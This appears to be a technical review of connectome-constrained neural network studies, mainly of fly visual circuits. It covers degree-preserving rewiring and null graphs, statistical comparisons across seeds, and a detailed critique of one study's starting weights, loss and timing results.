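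In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) simulated the circuit that a larval zebrafish uses to follow moving scenery. They had a language model write and refine programs to predict the activity of the circuit's 36 units. On familiar kinds of visual motion, the best program's error was almost ten times lower than standard forecasting methods' error. The program's accuracy fell sharply on a kind of motion that the team had held back. It had largely left out the connections that carry visual signals into one group of neurons, and instead contained loops within that group that the simulated circuit did not have.

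The team then repeated the search with information about which connections exist, but not their strengths or signs. The best program now recovered both the signs and the relative strengths, and its error in estimating how units affect each other was more than 30 times lower. It also performed much better on the unfamiliar motion. The connection information may not account for all of the improvement, because the team also supplied the order of the circuit's stages and the role of its inputs. The experiment did not test whether a wiring diagram helps to predict unrecorded neurons, because the team trained the programs on recordings of all 36 units.

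### Why flyvis could predict recordings

Lappalainen and colleagues trained flyvis on a task, without using any recordings, and it still predicted much of what the fly's neurons do. This is consistent with the theory because flyvis had constraints that the student network did not.

The largest difference is probably parameter sharing. The student can have a different gain and bias for every neuron, whereas all flyvis neurons of one type share a time constant and a resting voltage. If each of its 45,669 neurons had separate values, flyvis would have 91,338 of these parameters to learn instead of 130. Sharing rules out solutions in which one Mi1 cell is too sensitive and its neighbour compensates. This constraint comes from the cell-type labels, not from the wiring alone.

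Sparse wiring helps as well, because it leaves fewer paths by which one neuron can compensate for another. A broad task helps too. The flyvis readout receives input from 34 cell types and has to estimate motion at every point in the image, which constrains far more neurons than a single output would. In one respect flyvis was given less information than the student, because it had to learn the overall strength of the connections between each pair of cell types.

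The standard of success also differed. Many of the flyvis tests checked only whether a model correctly predicted a cell's preference for light or dark, which even models with random parameters mostly got right.

The preferred direction of T4c was much less certain in flyvis. As the theory would suggest, knowing T4c's tuning was enough to determine the tuning of Mi4 and Mi9 too.

### What this means for comparing wirings

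Researchers who compare a connectome with a rewired network usually compare task scores, but networks with equal scores can work by different mechanisms, and the difference may appear only when someone alters the networks. In the two-neuron chain, adding a connection of strength 1 from neuron 1 directly to the output raises the teacher's output from 1 to 3, but the student's only to 1.5. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) describes the same difficulty in circuits that generate rhythms, where neurons that behave alike in isolation can respond very differently to the same change in connectivity. So if one trained model's score collapses after rewiring, another model with the same original wiring and score might have kept its score after the same rewiring. According to *FlyHack*, a connectome is valuable because it makes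 rival explanations concrete enough to test, though it does not single one out.

Networks with the same wiring can also perform very differently depending on their parameters. Flyvis models with random parameters and trained readouts estimated motion less well than fully trained models with identical wiring. Adjusting only a few properties per neuron or connection can be enough for several visual tasks. Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, kept the fly's wiring fixed and adjusted only synaptic gains and neurons' thresholds, and the model could still distinguish colours, shapes and numbers of objects.

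This makes it risky to compare two wirings at a single parameter setting. Suppose that a task requires an output of 1 for an input of 1, and compare the two-neuron chain with a parallel circuit in which the input drives both neurons and the output is their sum:

| Gains | Output of the chain | Output of the parallel circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

The chain performs the task perfectly with the first pair of gains, and the parallel circuit does so with the second. If each circuit can learn its own gains, both solve the task. Which wiring works better for the animal depends on its neurons' actual gains, which a connectome does not include.

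## Random and rewired comparison graphs

A claim that the fly's wiring is "better than random" for learning means little unless the reader knows which properties of the connectome the null graph kept. If it kept only the number of connections, the fly's wiring might perform better because a few of its neurons have far more partners than the rest. A null graph that also keeps each neuron's number of partners rules out that explanation, but not others.

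This kind of comparison is much older than brain maps. *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues, 2016) traces it to a 1938 study by Moreno and Jennings, who asked 26 girls at a New York training school to name their three preferred dining partners. Moreno and Jennings compared the answers with seven graphs randomised by hand. Each girl still made three choices in these graphs, but the number of times she was chosen could vary, so the comparison partly tested popularity.

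### Matching only the counts

A naive random graph has the same number of neurons and connections as the connectome, and sometimes the same number of self-connections, but is otherwise random. If the connectome does better than this graph, something about its arrangement probably matters, but that could be as simple as how unevenly the connections are distributed across neurons.

The average neuron in the male fly map has about 153 outgoing connections. If the same connections were placed at random, nearly every neuron would have between 110 and 200. Real neurons vary far more. In a mapped piece of mouse visual cortex, one neuron has 881 partners, 13% of all the neurons in the sample (Salova and Kovács, 2024, *Combined topological and spatial constraints are required to capture the structure of neural connectomes*). A neuron with that many inputs can become much more active than its neighbours,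 which affects the whole network's activity and training. Fosdick and colleagues note that researchers usually avoid comparing real networks with naive random graphs, because almost any real network looks richly structured next to one.

### Rewiring by swaps

The usual remedy is degree-preserving rewiring, which changes which neurons are connected but keeps each neuron's numbers of incoming and outgoing connections. The standard method, the double-edge swap, picks two connections at random, a→b and c→d, and exchanges their targets to give a→d and c→b. It rejects any swap that would connect a neuron to itself or duplicate an existing connection.

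The four-neuron network from the start of this report has the connections A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D and D→B. Three of its ten possible pairs show the rules at work:

- A→C and B→D become A→D and B→C. This swap is valid. It breaks the two-way link between B and D and creates a loop, B→C→D→B.
- A→B and B→D would become A→D and B→B. The method rejects this swap because B would connect to itself.
- A→C and D→B would become A→B and D→C. The method rejects this one because A→B already exists.

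Only one other pair gives a valid swap (A→B and C→D become A→D and C→B). Both valid swaps connect A directly to D, so the input reaches D one step sooner than in the original. Degree-preserving rewiring can therefore add shortcuts as well as remove structure.

Repeated swaps can turn this network into three others, making four graphs with the same degrees:

| Connections | Valid swaps | Share of time, counting accepted swaps only | Share of time, counting every attempt |
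|---|---|---|---|
| A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D, D→B (original) | 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| A→C, A→D, B→D, C→B, D→B | 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| A→B, A→D, B→C, C→D, D→B | 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| A→B, A→D, B→D, C→B, D→C | 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 |

A fair null model should produce all four equally often. Milo, Kashtan and colleagues, in *On the uniform generation of random graphs with prescribed degree sequences*, achieve this by counting a rejected swap as a step that leaves the network unchanged. Counting only accepted swaps over-represents graphs with more valid swaps. *Generating constrained random graphs using multiple edge switches* (2010) explains that counting every attempt makes the sampling uniform as long as swaps can reach every graph. But a loop of three neurons, A→B→C→A, has no valid swaps, so swapping can't produce the reversed loop, which has the same degrees.

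Counting accepted swaps instead of proposed ones probably makes little difference in a large, sparse network. Cho and colleagues counted accepted swaps when they rewired the male map, and they rejected only about 1.3% of proposals. The rules for rejecting swaps can matter more. Fosdick and colleagues analysed three datasets and found that conclusions changed with choices such as whether to allow self-connections and duplicate connections.

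Each swapped connection also needs a synapse count and sign. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, keeps both with the sending neuron, so an inhibitory cell stays inhibitory. The receiving neuron keeps the same number of inputs, but their total strength may change.

### How much of the original wiring survives

Each accepted swap replaces two of a network's m connections, so a given original connection escapes a single swap with probability 1 − 2/m. If there are s accepted swaps per connection, or sm in total, the probability that it escapes them all is

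(1 − 2/m)^(sm) ≈ e^(−2s)

*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* made 250,000 accepted swaps for each of its rewired versions of flyvis. The network has 1,513,231 connections, but the 12,380 self-connections stayed fixed, which left 1,500,851 to rewire. Each swap changes two connections, so each connection was swapped about 0.333 times on average, and roughly 72% (e^(−0.333)) of the connections in the rewired graph are still the original ones. Patterns made of several connections are less likely to survive intact, and only about 51% of two-way links (0.72 squared) and 37% of three-neuron loops (0.72 cubed) should remain. If a network trained on such a graph matches the connectome's score, that may be because it keeps most of the connectome's wiring.

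Cho and colleagues made five accepted swaps per connection. By the same formula, the swaps never touched e^(−10), or about 0.0045%, of the male map's 25.6 million connections, which is about 1,160 connections. But the team measured an overlap of about 0.59% with the original, or some 151,000 connections. Almost all of these must be connections that one swap removed and a later swap happened to re-create.

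Random rewiring is most likely to re-create connections between neurons that have many of them. The chance that it connects neuron i to neuron j is roughly the number of connections i sends, times the number j receives, divided by m. This chance is about 0.09% when both numbers are the average of 153, and about 4% when both are 1,000. Well-connected neurons account for a large share of the map's connections, so the overall overlap is above 0.09%.

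### How many swaps are enough

No proven bound on the number of steps needed to randomize a graph is small enough to be practical. *A stopping criterion for Markov chains when generating independent random graphs* (Ray, Pinar and Seshadhri, 2012) cites an upper bound that grows with the sixth power of the number of connections. For a network of 1,000 connections, that is about 10¹⁸ steps. Researchers therefore rely on rules of thumb and on measurements of when the graph stops changing in relevant ways.

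Milo and colleagues found that about 100 attempted swaps per connection were more than adequate for many networks. In the gene-regulation network of the bacterium *E. coli*, the count of one three-node pattern settled after about one swap per connection. Ray and colleagues recommend 5 to 30 swaps per connection. They measured properties such as clustering (how often two partners of a neuron are also connected to each other) in several networks, including the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. The results were still far from their final values after half a swap per connection, but the results after 5 and 7.5 swaps were nearly indistinguishable.

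Dutta, Fosdick and Clauset (2021), in *Sampling random graphs with specified degree sequences*, use a statistical test to decide when to stop swapping, rather than a fixed number of swaps. They track how strongly nodes of similar degree tend to connect to each other, which is quick to update after each swap, and stop when the test shows that this measure has settled. They also show how to choose the gap between samples when several null graphs come from one long run. Graphs taken close together are nearly identical, because each swap changes only two connections.

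By these standards, 0.17 swaps per connection is far too few to produce an independent random graph, and five is at the low end of the recommended range. The tests used networks smaller than a whole fly brain, so it is useful to check the overlap and a few other properties of each null graph.

### Keeping cell types and distances

Degree-preserving rewiring can connect any neuron to any other. If the connectome outperforms a graph rewired this way, which neurons connect seems to matter, but the benefit might come only from connecting the right cell types. Researchers can test this by swapping the targets of two connections only when both sending neurons share a type and both receiving neurons share a type. An Mi9→T4a connection could then exchange targets only with another Mi9→T4a connection. Park describes a coarser version that shuffles connections within blocks defined by broad cell class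 and brain hemisphere.

Rewiring within cell types tests whether it matters which individual cells connect, but distance is a confound. In flyvis, rewiring might connect an Mi9 cell to a T4 cell on the far side of the eye. A worse score could then mean only that detecting motion requires comparing neighbouring points in the image, as a convolutional network does.

To test whether short connections explain the connectome's advantage, researchers can swap connections only among neighbouring cells, or only when the new connections fall into the same distance bins as the old ones. If the connectome still does better than the rewired graphs, its advantage probably comes from something more specific. Cell types remain a possible explanation unless the rewired graphs preserve those too.

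Salova and Kovács studied how well distance and degree explain real wiring, using maps of most of a fly's central brain, part of a mouse's visual cortex and a sample of human temporal cortex. They ignored the direction and strength of connections. In all three maps, the chance that two neurons connect falls roughly exponentially with the distance between their centres. In the mouse, it drops by a factor of about 2.7 for every additional 0.05 mm.

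Neither degree nor distance alone was enough to reproduce the mouse wiring. In a random model that kept only the neurons' degrees, connected neurons were on average 2.6 times as far apart as in the real tissue. A model based only on distance produced too few hubs, which are neurons with very many partners, and gave the mouse's largest hub about a tenth of its real number.

Their combined model keeps both the degrees and the total length of the connections. The probability of a connection between neurons i and j has the form

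p = x_i x_j e^(−d/d₀) / (1 + x_i x_j e^(−d/d₀))

Here d is the distance between the neurons, and d₀ sets how quickly connections become rarer with distance. Each neuron has its own x, chosen so that its expected number of partners equals its actual number. This model preserves degrees only on average, whereas swaps preserve them exactly. It generally matched the number of triangles and other small patterns better than either simpler model, although it was not designed to reproduce them.

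The combined model still permits connections that could not exist in the animal. A synapse requires two neurons to touch, but only 32% of the model's connections in the fly and 64% in the mouse are between neurons that do. The distance between two neurons' centres is a poor guide to contact when their branches are long. Salova and Kovács also built models that allow connections only between touching neurons. All of these comparisons concern graph structure, so they show which null models resemble a brain but not which ones learn as well as a brain's wiring.

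### Reciprocity, motifs and feedback

A null graph can also match more abstract properties. *Constrained Markovian dynamics of random graphs* (2009) gives a general method that uses swaps to favour graphs with a chosen property while keeping every neuron's degree. The researcher defines a penalty H, such as one for having too few two-way links, and the process eventually produces each graph with probability proportional to e^(−H).

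| Property the null graph also keeps | What a win for the connectome would suggest | What could still explain the win |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity, the share of connections that run both ways | The benefit is not just from two-way links | Longer loops, cell types, distance |
| Motifs, patterns of three or four neurons | Organisation on a larger scale matters | Communities, long-range routes |
| Communities, groups of neurons with dense internal connections | The detailed wiring within or between groups matters | Motifs, direct routes from input to output |
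| Path lengths from input to output | The benefit is not just from signals taking the right number of steps | The number of parallel routes, feedback |
| Spectral radius, a measure of how strongly feedback amplifies activity | The benefit is not just from overall amplification | Most other features of the arrangement |

Degree-preserving rewiring can change several of these at once. In the male map, 29.9% of connections run both ways, compared with about 0.52% in Cho and colleagues' rewired graphs. Rewiring also reduced the average shortest route from a sensory neuron to an output neuron from 2.55 steps to 1.38. Any advantage over these graphs could therefore come from two-way links, longer routes or something else that rewiring removed.

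Spectral radius depends on the weights as well as the wiring. In the four-neuron network, the only loop is B→D→B, whose weights are 1 and 0.5. Each trip around it takes two steps and multiplies activity by 0.5, so the spectral radius is the square root of 0.5, about 0.71. If each weight stays with its sending neuron in the swap that created B→C→D→B, the weights around the new loop are 1, −0.2 and 0.5, which multiply to −0.1 over three steps. The spectral radius falls to the cube root of 0.1, about 0.46, so feedback fades faster. Multiplying all the weights by about 1.5 would restore the original value without changing the wiring.

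Matching more properties usually takes more swaps. Ray and colleagues also tested rewiring that preserves the number of connections between nodes of each pair of degrees, for which their formula gives twice as many swaps. In a social network with 405,740 connections, about 90% of the connections they checked had become independent of the starting graph after 30 swaps per connection, but one took 720 swaps per connection.

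### Several graphs and several seeds

One rewired graph might be unusually easy or hard to train, so a fair comparison needs several. It also needs several seeds, because the same graph can score very differently when training starts from other random values. Cho and colleagues trained three graphs three times each on a small language task, with these scores:

| Graph | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
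| Male fly map | 71.4% | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| Rewired graph 1 | 38.0% | 55.7% | 45.8% |
| Rewired graph 2 | 58.9% | 37.5% | 42.2% |

The second rewired graph beat the other by 21 points in the first run and lost to it by 18 in the next. Someone who had trained each graph only once could easily have mistaken this chance difference for an effect of the wiring. The fly map's lead over both graphs was larger and held in every run.

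The team also trained 20 rewired graphs once each and ranked the fly map among them. They computed its rank fraction by counting the rewired graphs that scored at least as well as the fly map, adding one, and dividing by 21. The rewired graphs scored between 37.0% and 58.9%, and the fly map scored 71.4%, so its fraction was 1/21, or 0.048. If the fly map were a random draw from the same collection, it would have a 1 in 21 chance of coming first.

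With 20 rewired graphs, the fraction cannot be smaller than 1/21, however large the connectome's lead. Reaching 1/100 would take 99 rewired graphs. A researcher who would have been equally interested in the connectome coming last should double 1/21 to about 0.095. Training each graph with more seeds does not lower the smallest possible fraction. *Topological Sensitivity* trained five rewired graphs with three seeds each, which gives 15 comparisons but only five independent null graphs, so its smallest possible fraction is 1/6.

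The fraction can be read as a probability only if the researchers also treated all the graphs alike. If they tuned the learning rate on the connectome and reused it for the other graphs, the connectome might rank first because of the tuning. Even a fair ranking is based on one animal's wiring, and testing more rewired graphs cannot show whether another fly's wiring would do as well.

### When a null graph keeps too much

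*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* makes a strong case for strict null graphs. It argues that researchers often present known features of the brain as new discoveries because their null graphs leave those features out. In its example, a simulated cortical network has a core of regions that are easy to activate. The core scores 3.02 on the chosen measure, significantly above the typical 2.72 in null graphs that preserve only degrees (p < 0.01). When the null graphs also preserve the network's communities, the typical score rises to 3.00 and the difference is no longer significant (p = 0.36). The core still exists, but the second comparison shows that degrees and communities are enough to produce it.

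The same logic can mislead when applied to learning. If the fly's wiring helps because it has many two-way links, a null graph with the same reciprocity might learn just as well. That would mean that reciprocity, together with the other properties the null graph kept, is enough to explain the benefit, not that the wiring doesn't matter. Training on several null graphs, each keeping one more property than the last, can show at which point the advantage disappears. What each null graph randomises also matters. Park found that standard rewiring gave simulated flies direct routes from smell to movement that the real wiring almost entirely lacks.

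Adding constraints also leaves fewer graphs to compare. In the four-neuron example, four graphs have the right degrees. Two of them also keep the two-way link between B and D. If A also must not connect directly to D, only the original is left, so no comparison can find a difference.

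## Starting weights and comparison graphs in the fly visual network

In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (April 2026), Nalin Dhiman tested whether the fly's visual wiring helps a network learn. Dhiman trained flyvis with its measured connections and then with null graphs. The fly's wiring looked far better at first, but its lead disappeared once all the networks started from untrained weights and the null graphs kept each neuron's number of connections. The study clearly shows how a comparison of wirings can go wrong, but the final tie is harder to interpret because the networks may not have learned anything by the time Dhiman compared them.

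### Three comparisons

All the networks had the same numbers of neurons and connections, and all were trained to identify the direction of a moving edge. Dhiman used moving edges for training, whereas Turaga Lab's *Moving edge responses*, a tutorial from the group that built flyvis, uses them to probe networks that have already been trained. The 12 stimuli were a bright edge and a dark edge, each moving in six directions 60° apart, with 269 frames per stimulus. A linear readout converted the activity of cells at the centre of the network into two numbers, whose targets were the cosine and sine of the direction. For an edge moving at 60°, the targets were (0.5, 0.87).

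Dhiman measured the loss and the average size of the neurons' activity after 5 and 10 steps of gradient descent. Each step used the same 12 stimuli, and each comparison used three seeds.

In the first comparison, both networks started from a checkpoint trained on the fly's wiring, and the null graph was a naive random one. After five updates, the fly's wiring had a loss of 0.514 and an activity of 0.656, while the random graph had a loss of 0.698 and an activity of 1.861, almost three times as high. After ten updates, the losses were 0.499 and 0.557, and the activities 0.740 and 1.379, respectively. The random graph had closed about two thirds of the gap in loss in five further updates.

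For the second comparison, Dhiman started both networks from the same random values instead of the checkpoint. The third comparison kept the random start but replaced the naive random graph with a degree-preserving one. The table shows the null graph's result minus the fly's, so a positive loss gap means the fly's wiring had the lower loss.

| Starting weights | Null graph | Updates | Loss gap | Activity gap |
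|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the fly's wiring | Naive random | 5 | +0.1841 | +1.2056 |
| Trained on the fly's wiring | Naive random | 10 | +0.0583 | +0.6397 |
| Random | Naive random | 5 | −0.0020 | +0.0323 |
| Random | Naive random | 10 | −0.0020 | +0.0202 |
| Random | Degree-preserving, one graph | 5 | +0.0003 | −0.0106 |
| Random | Degree-preserving, one graph | 10 | −0.0018 | −0.0087 |
| Random | Degree-preserving, five graphs | 5 | +0.0017 | −0.0108 |

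The last row averages 15 pairings of a rewired graph with a seed. The mean loss was 0.5155 for the fly's wiring and 0.5172 for the rewired graphs. Losses typically varied by about 0.006 from run to run, so the difference of 0.0017 is well within that variation.

The table suggests that the starting weights caused nearly all of the gap in both loss and activity, although Dhiman attributes the activity gap to the weak null graph. Changing the starting weights while keeping the naive random graph shrank the activity gap after five updates by 97%, from 1.2056 to 0.0323. The stricter null graph changed only the remaining gap, which was small enough to reverse early in training. The rewired graphs were about 1.6% more active than the fly's wiring before training and about 2% less active after five updates.

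Dhiman did not try the fourth combination, in which a degree-preserving graph starts from the checkpoint, so the study can't show whether a stricter null graph would have reduced the original gap by itself. An experiment by Liu suggests that it might not have. Liu took flyvis parameters trained on the real wiring and applied them to a network in which degree-preserving swaps had changed the target cell types. On the original film task, where error is the average distance between the predicted and true motion arrows, the rewired network had a median error of 63, compared with about 5.25 for the real wiring and 5.77 for a network that predicts no motion anywhere.

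### Why trained weights fail on another graph

Training adjusts each weight to suit the weights around it. Suppose a neuron receives excitation of 1.0 from each of two cells and inhibition of 1.8 from a third, for a net input of 0.2. A swap then moves the inhibitory connection to another neuron and replaces it with an excitatory one of strength 1.0. The neuron still has three inputs, but they now add up to 3.0, fifteen times as much as before.

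Untrained weights are not balanced in this way. If all three connections had a strength of 0.1, the same swap would raise the total input from 0.1 to 0.3, a much smaller change. In a recurrent network, an overactive neuron also drives its targets too hard, and some of that activity may return to it through loops. This probably explains why the random graph was much more active than the fly's wiring when it started from the checkpoint, but only slightly more active when it started from random values. The checkpoint also contained resting voltages and time constants that training had adjusted to the fly's connections.

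Starting from the checkpoint seems to have hurt the random graph's performance without helping the fly's wiring much. After five updates, the fly's wiring had a loss of 0.514 from the checkpoint and 0.5155 from a random start. The random graph had a loss of 0.698 from the checkpoint and about 0.51 from a random start. Someone who saw only the checkpoint results could easily have concluded that the fly's wiring learned quickly, when the large gap existed because the random graph had started with unsuitable weights.

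Liu points out that machine-learning researchers have met the same problem. In pruning, they remove weak connections from a trained network and then train the remainder a little further. Some pruned designs seemed valuable until researchers trained them from scratch and found that the benefit had come from the inherited weights. Automated searches for good network designs sometimes save time by letting many candidates share one set of weights, but the resulting rankings agree poorly with those from training each candidate separately.

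Inherited weights also complicate Dhiman's analysis of how the networks distributed their activity. In the fly's wiring, the most active tenth of the neurons accounted for 28% of all activity, compared with 33% in the random graph. The tenth of connections that carried the most activity accounted for 60% of the total, compared with 69%. These figures do not show that the fly's wiring itself makes image processing more even or economical, because they come only from the comparison that started from the checkpoint. Dhiman explicitly treats them as a description, not as evidence that the wiring causes the difference. The analysis also reports total activity of about 30,400 for the fly's wiring and 79,300 for the random graph, but these totals add no further evidence because they are the average activities multiplied by the 45,669 neurons.

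### How little training ten updates is

According to Liu, the original flyvis models trained for about 250,000 updates. Ten updates is about 0.004% of that. Dhiman chose a short training period to study early learning, and lists it among the study's limitations.

How far training can move the parameters depends on the learning rate as well as the number of updates. Dhiman used a rate of 0.001 with Adam, a version of gradient descent that moves each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per update, so ten updates can move a parameter by about 0.01. In Turaga Lab's *Optic flow task*, another tutorial, flyvis trains on a single batch of film clips for 1,000 updates at a rate of 0.00001, which allows about the same total movement. Its error falls by about 3%, from 10.71 to 10.35. The tutorial uses a different task and readout, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to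 expect much learning from ten of Dhiman's updates.

The tie came early in training, so a difference could still appear later. The fly's wiring might learn faster once the readout has found useful cells, or reach a lower final loss, but it might also do worse. Each run trained and scored the network on the same 12 stimuli, so the study also can't show which wiring would generalise better to edges moving at other speeds or angles.

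### Had any network learned the task?

A simple baseline for the losses is a network that ignores its input and always outputs (0, 0). For an edge moving at 60°, its squared errors would be 0.25 for the cosine and 0.75 for the sine, which average 0.5. The average is the same for every direction because the squared cosine and sine always add up to 1. No other constant output does better, because the six directions are evenly spaced and their targets average (0, 0).

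Without any information about the direction, the score is therefore 1 if the code adds the two errors, or 0.5 if it averages them. The formula in *Topological Sensitivity* adds them. But the text calls the loss "mean squared error", and the standard function of that name in PyTorch, the software flyvis runs on, averages them.

If the code averages, a loss of 0.5155 is slightly worse than always answering (0, 0). The best result in the study, 0.499 for the fly's wiring after ten updates from the checkpoint, is better by only 0.001. Even a faint correct signal would lower the loss by much more than this. If a network always pointed in the right direction, but with an output only a tenth of the proper length, its loss would be

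(1 + 0.1² − 2 × 0.1)/2 = 0.405

On this reading, the large gap in the first comparison wasn't a difference in learning either. When a network's outputs are unrelated to the direction, they add half their squared length to the loss. A loss of 0.698 would correspond to a typical output length of about 0.63, and a loss of 0.514 to about 0.17. The random graph was much more active, so its readout probably produced longer wrong outputs.

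If the code adds the two errors, the networks removed almost half of the error within five updates, and the tie would be evidence about early learning. Three results make this unlikely. Starting from the checkpoint, the fly's wiring improved only from 0.514 to 0.499 between the fifth and tenth updates, which would be an abrupt slowdown after such a fast start. The checkpoint should also have helped, because training on film had already made many of the network's T4 and T5 cells respond to the direction of moving edges, yet the loss was almost the same as from a random start. And from random starts, three very different kinds of graph had losses within about 0.004 of each other, all just above 0.5.

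This evidence doesn't prove how the code calculated the loss, but averaging fits the results much better. If the code averaged the loss, the equal losses show only that no network had begun to solve the task, not that the networks learn equally well. The finding about starting weights still holds whatever the gap measured, because the first comparison produced a large gap and changing the starting weights removed it.

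### What the rewiring left in place

Flyvis stores its connections in a table, one per row. Turaga Lab's tutorial *Connectome* prints part of this table, where each row lists the two neurons, their cell types, the synapse count and the sign. In the first row, an R1 photoreceptor connects to the L1 cell in the same column, with 40 synapses and a negative sign.

Dhiman changed which neurons the rows connect but kept each row's parameters. After rewiring, a row with the count, sign and trained strength of an R1→L1 connection may lead from R1 to some other cell. In the naive random graph it may connect any two neurons, so one neuron can have a mix of excitatory and inhibitory outputs that its cell type would not have in the fly. All the graphs kept the 2,959 fixed parameters, which hold the fly's synapse counts and signs. The comparison therefore tests the placement of the connections but not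 the usefulness of the measured counts and signs.

This rewiring also disrupts parameter sharing. In flyvis, the R1→L1 connections in all 721 columns share one trainable strength. In the degree-preserving graphs, about 28% of connections have moved, so roughly 200 of these 721 would lead to unrelated cells. The shared strength still controls the moved connections, so if training strengthens R1→L1, it strengthens them too.

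This puts the rewired null graphs at a disadvantage that has little to do with their topology. If the fly's wiring had performed better after long training, that could have been because its shared parameters still matched its cell types. In principle, the same disadvantage makes a tie more impressive, since the rewired graphs performed as well despite it. But this holds only if the networks trained long enough for the disadvantage to show.

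The small number of swaps could bias the result in the other direction, since the degree-preserving graphs kept most of the fly's wiring. But this can't fully explain the tie in loss, because the naive random graph's loss was just as close to the fly's, even though that graph had almost none of the original connections except those from a neuron to itself.

Rewiring part of a graph can also impair it more than rewiring it fully. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. Shuffling 25–60% of the circuit impaired its ability to hold a direction in memory more than shuffling it as fully as possible, because the partial shuffles broke the circuit's ring without leaving another loop that could do the job. Dhiman's graphs, with about 28% of their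 connections moved, fall in the same range. The compass circuit is much smaller and has a different function, so the result may not carry over to motion vision. Still, we can't assume that more swaps would have made Dhiman's null graphs perform worse.

### The lattices that failed

Dhiman also tried two null graphs with more structure. In a ring lattice, each neuron connects only to its nearest neighbours around a circle. A small-world graph is similar but adds a few long-distance shortcuts. These would have been useful comparisons because the fly's visual wiring is also mostly local. If a lattice had matched the fly's wiring after proper training, short connections alone might have explained the fly network's performance.

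Both kinds of graph failed before Dhiman could make a controlled comparison, because their calculations produced non-finite values. Dhiman does not identify the cause, but runaway feedback is plausible because the flyvis neurons have no upper limit on their activity. A loop that multiplied activity by 1.1 at every step would increase it by a factor of more than 100 billion over 269 steps. Scaling the weights down might have kept the lattices stable, so their failure is not evidence that the fly's wiring is better.

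The degree-preserving graphs did not have this problem. Before training, they had nearly the same average activity as the fly's wiring, and the average size of their gradients was similar (8.96 against 9.75, with a spread of about 4 in each case). Dhiman did not match the spectral radius, so the strength of feedback could still have differed in ways that would not show up within ten updates.

### What follows from the tie

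The study shows that a large early advantage for a connectome can come from weights trained on that connectome. It also shows, on a much smaller scale, that the choice of null graph can decide which network appears more active. It does not rule out a learning advantage from the fly's wiring, even on this task. Dhiman limits the conclusions to early learning on one task, but the statement that apparent advantages "do not robustly persist under degree-preserving controls" could suggest a broader result.

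Dhiman originally found an advantage over a naive random graph. Dhiman tested degree-preserving graphs only from a random start, and found no advantage over them. Park later misdescribes the study as showing that an advantage over degree-preserving graphs largely disappears with a shared random start.

A stronger version of the experiment would train every graph from scratch until at least one had clearly learned to tell the directions apart, then test them all on moving edges that were not used in training. It would also need null graphs with many more swaps, restricted to connections between the same pair of cell types so that the shared strengths stayed attached to the right kinds of connection. If the fly's wiring still performed better, mismatched parameters could not explain the advantage. Equal performance would be much better evidence that the exact choice of partners matters little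 for learning this task.

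## What a difference in running time shows

In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, networks with the fly's wiring finished their updates sooner than those with random or rewired connections in every comparison, even after the differences in loss and activity had disappeared. But all the graphs had the same number of connections, and running time also depends on how a computer stores the network and what else the machine is doing, so the result doesn't establish that the fly's wiring needs less computation.

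### Four meanings of efficiency

An efficient network might need few updates to reach a given score, few arithmetic operations per update, little elapsed (wall-clock) time or little energy. These measures can conflict. If one network reaches the target score in 100 updates of two seconds each and another takes 150 updates of one second each, the first needs fewer updates but the second finishes 50 seconds earlier. Dhiman timed a fixed number of updates, so even perfect timings could not show which network would reach a given score first.

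Average activity is a rough proxy for an animal's energy use, because active neurons use more energy than quiet ones. But average activity has little effect on how long flyvis takes to run on an ordinary processor. At every step, the program multiplies each connection's strength by the sending neuron's activity, and this takes about as long for an activity of 0 as for 1.9. One pass through Dhiman's training data needs about 4.9 billion of these multiplications (1,513,231 connections × 269 frames × 12 stimuli), whichever graph the network uses.

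### How a sparse network runs on a processor

Because few pairs of neurons connect, the software stores only a list of the connections that exist. At each step, for each connection, it looks up the sending neuron's activity (gather), multiplies it by the connection's strength, and adds the result to the receiving neuron's total (scatter).

The multiplication is quick, but gathering and scattering can be slow. A typical processor fetches memory in blocks of 64 bytes, enough for 16 numbers at the usual four bytes each, and keeps recently used blocks in a small, fast memory called a cache. The processor can use a number that is already in the cache almost at once, but it may have to wait for one that isn't.

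The list that flyvis uses is in order. Its R1→L1 rows, which come first in Turaga Lab's *Connectome* tutorial, connect neuron 0 to neuron 5768, neuron 1 to neuron 5769, and so on. The activities of all 721 sending neurons are stored next to each other in memory, so they fill only 46 blocks. If they were scattered at random among the activities of the network's 45,669 neurons, the processor would have to read about 640 blocks to get the same 721 numbers.

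The programmer chooses how to number the nodes. Merkel, Toussing and colleagues (2024) explain in *Can Graph Reordering Speed Up Graph Neural Network Training?* that a node's number determines its place in memory, and that renumbering the nodes changes neither the graph nor the result of the computation.

### Gaps that do not grow with the number of updates

Five updates with the fly's wiring took 252 seconds in Dhiman's original comparison, which started from trained weights, but about 123 seconds in the comparison with five rewired graphs, which started from random weights. The starting weights do not change the number of multiplications, so the cause was probably a different machine, other programs running at the same time, or a change in the code. The difference of about 129 seconds is about twelve times the 10.7-second gap between the fly's wiring and the rewired graphs.

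The gaps also change oddly with the length of training. If each update takes longer on one graph than on another, the total extra time should double when the number of updates doubles.

| Starting weights | Null graph | Extra time, 5 updates | Extra time, 10 updates | Expected at 10 from the 5-update gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the fly's wiring | Naive random | 57.0 s | 99.1 s | 114.0 s |
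| Random | Naive random | 57.6 s | 369.6 s | 115.2 s |
| Random | Degree-preserving, one graph | 8.4 s | 4.0 s | 16.8 s |
| Random | Degree-preserving, five graphs | 10.7 s | not measured | 21.4 s |

The gap in running time nearly doubled only in the first comparison. In the second, it grew more than sixfold, but each figure is an average over three seeds, so a single run that stalled for about 13 minutes could account for the excess. In the third, the gap halved.

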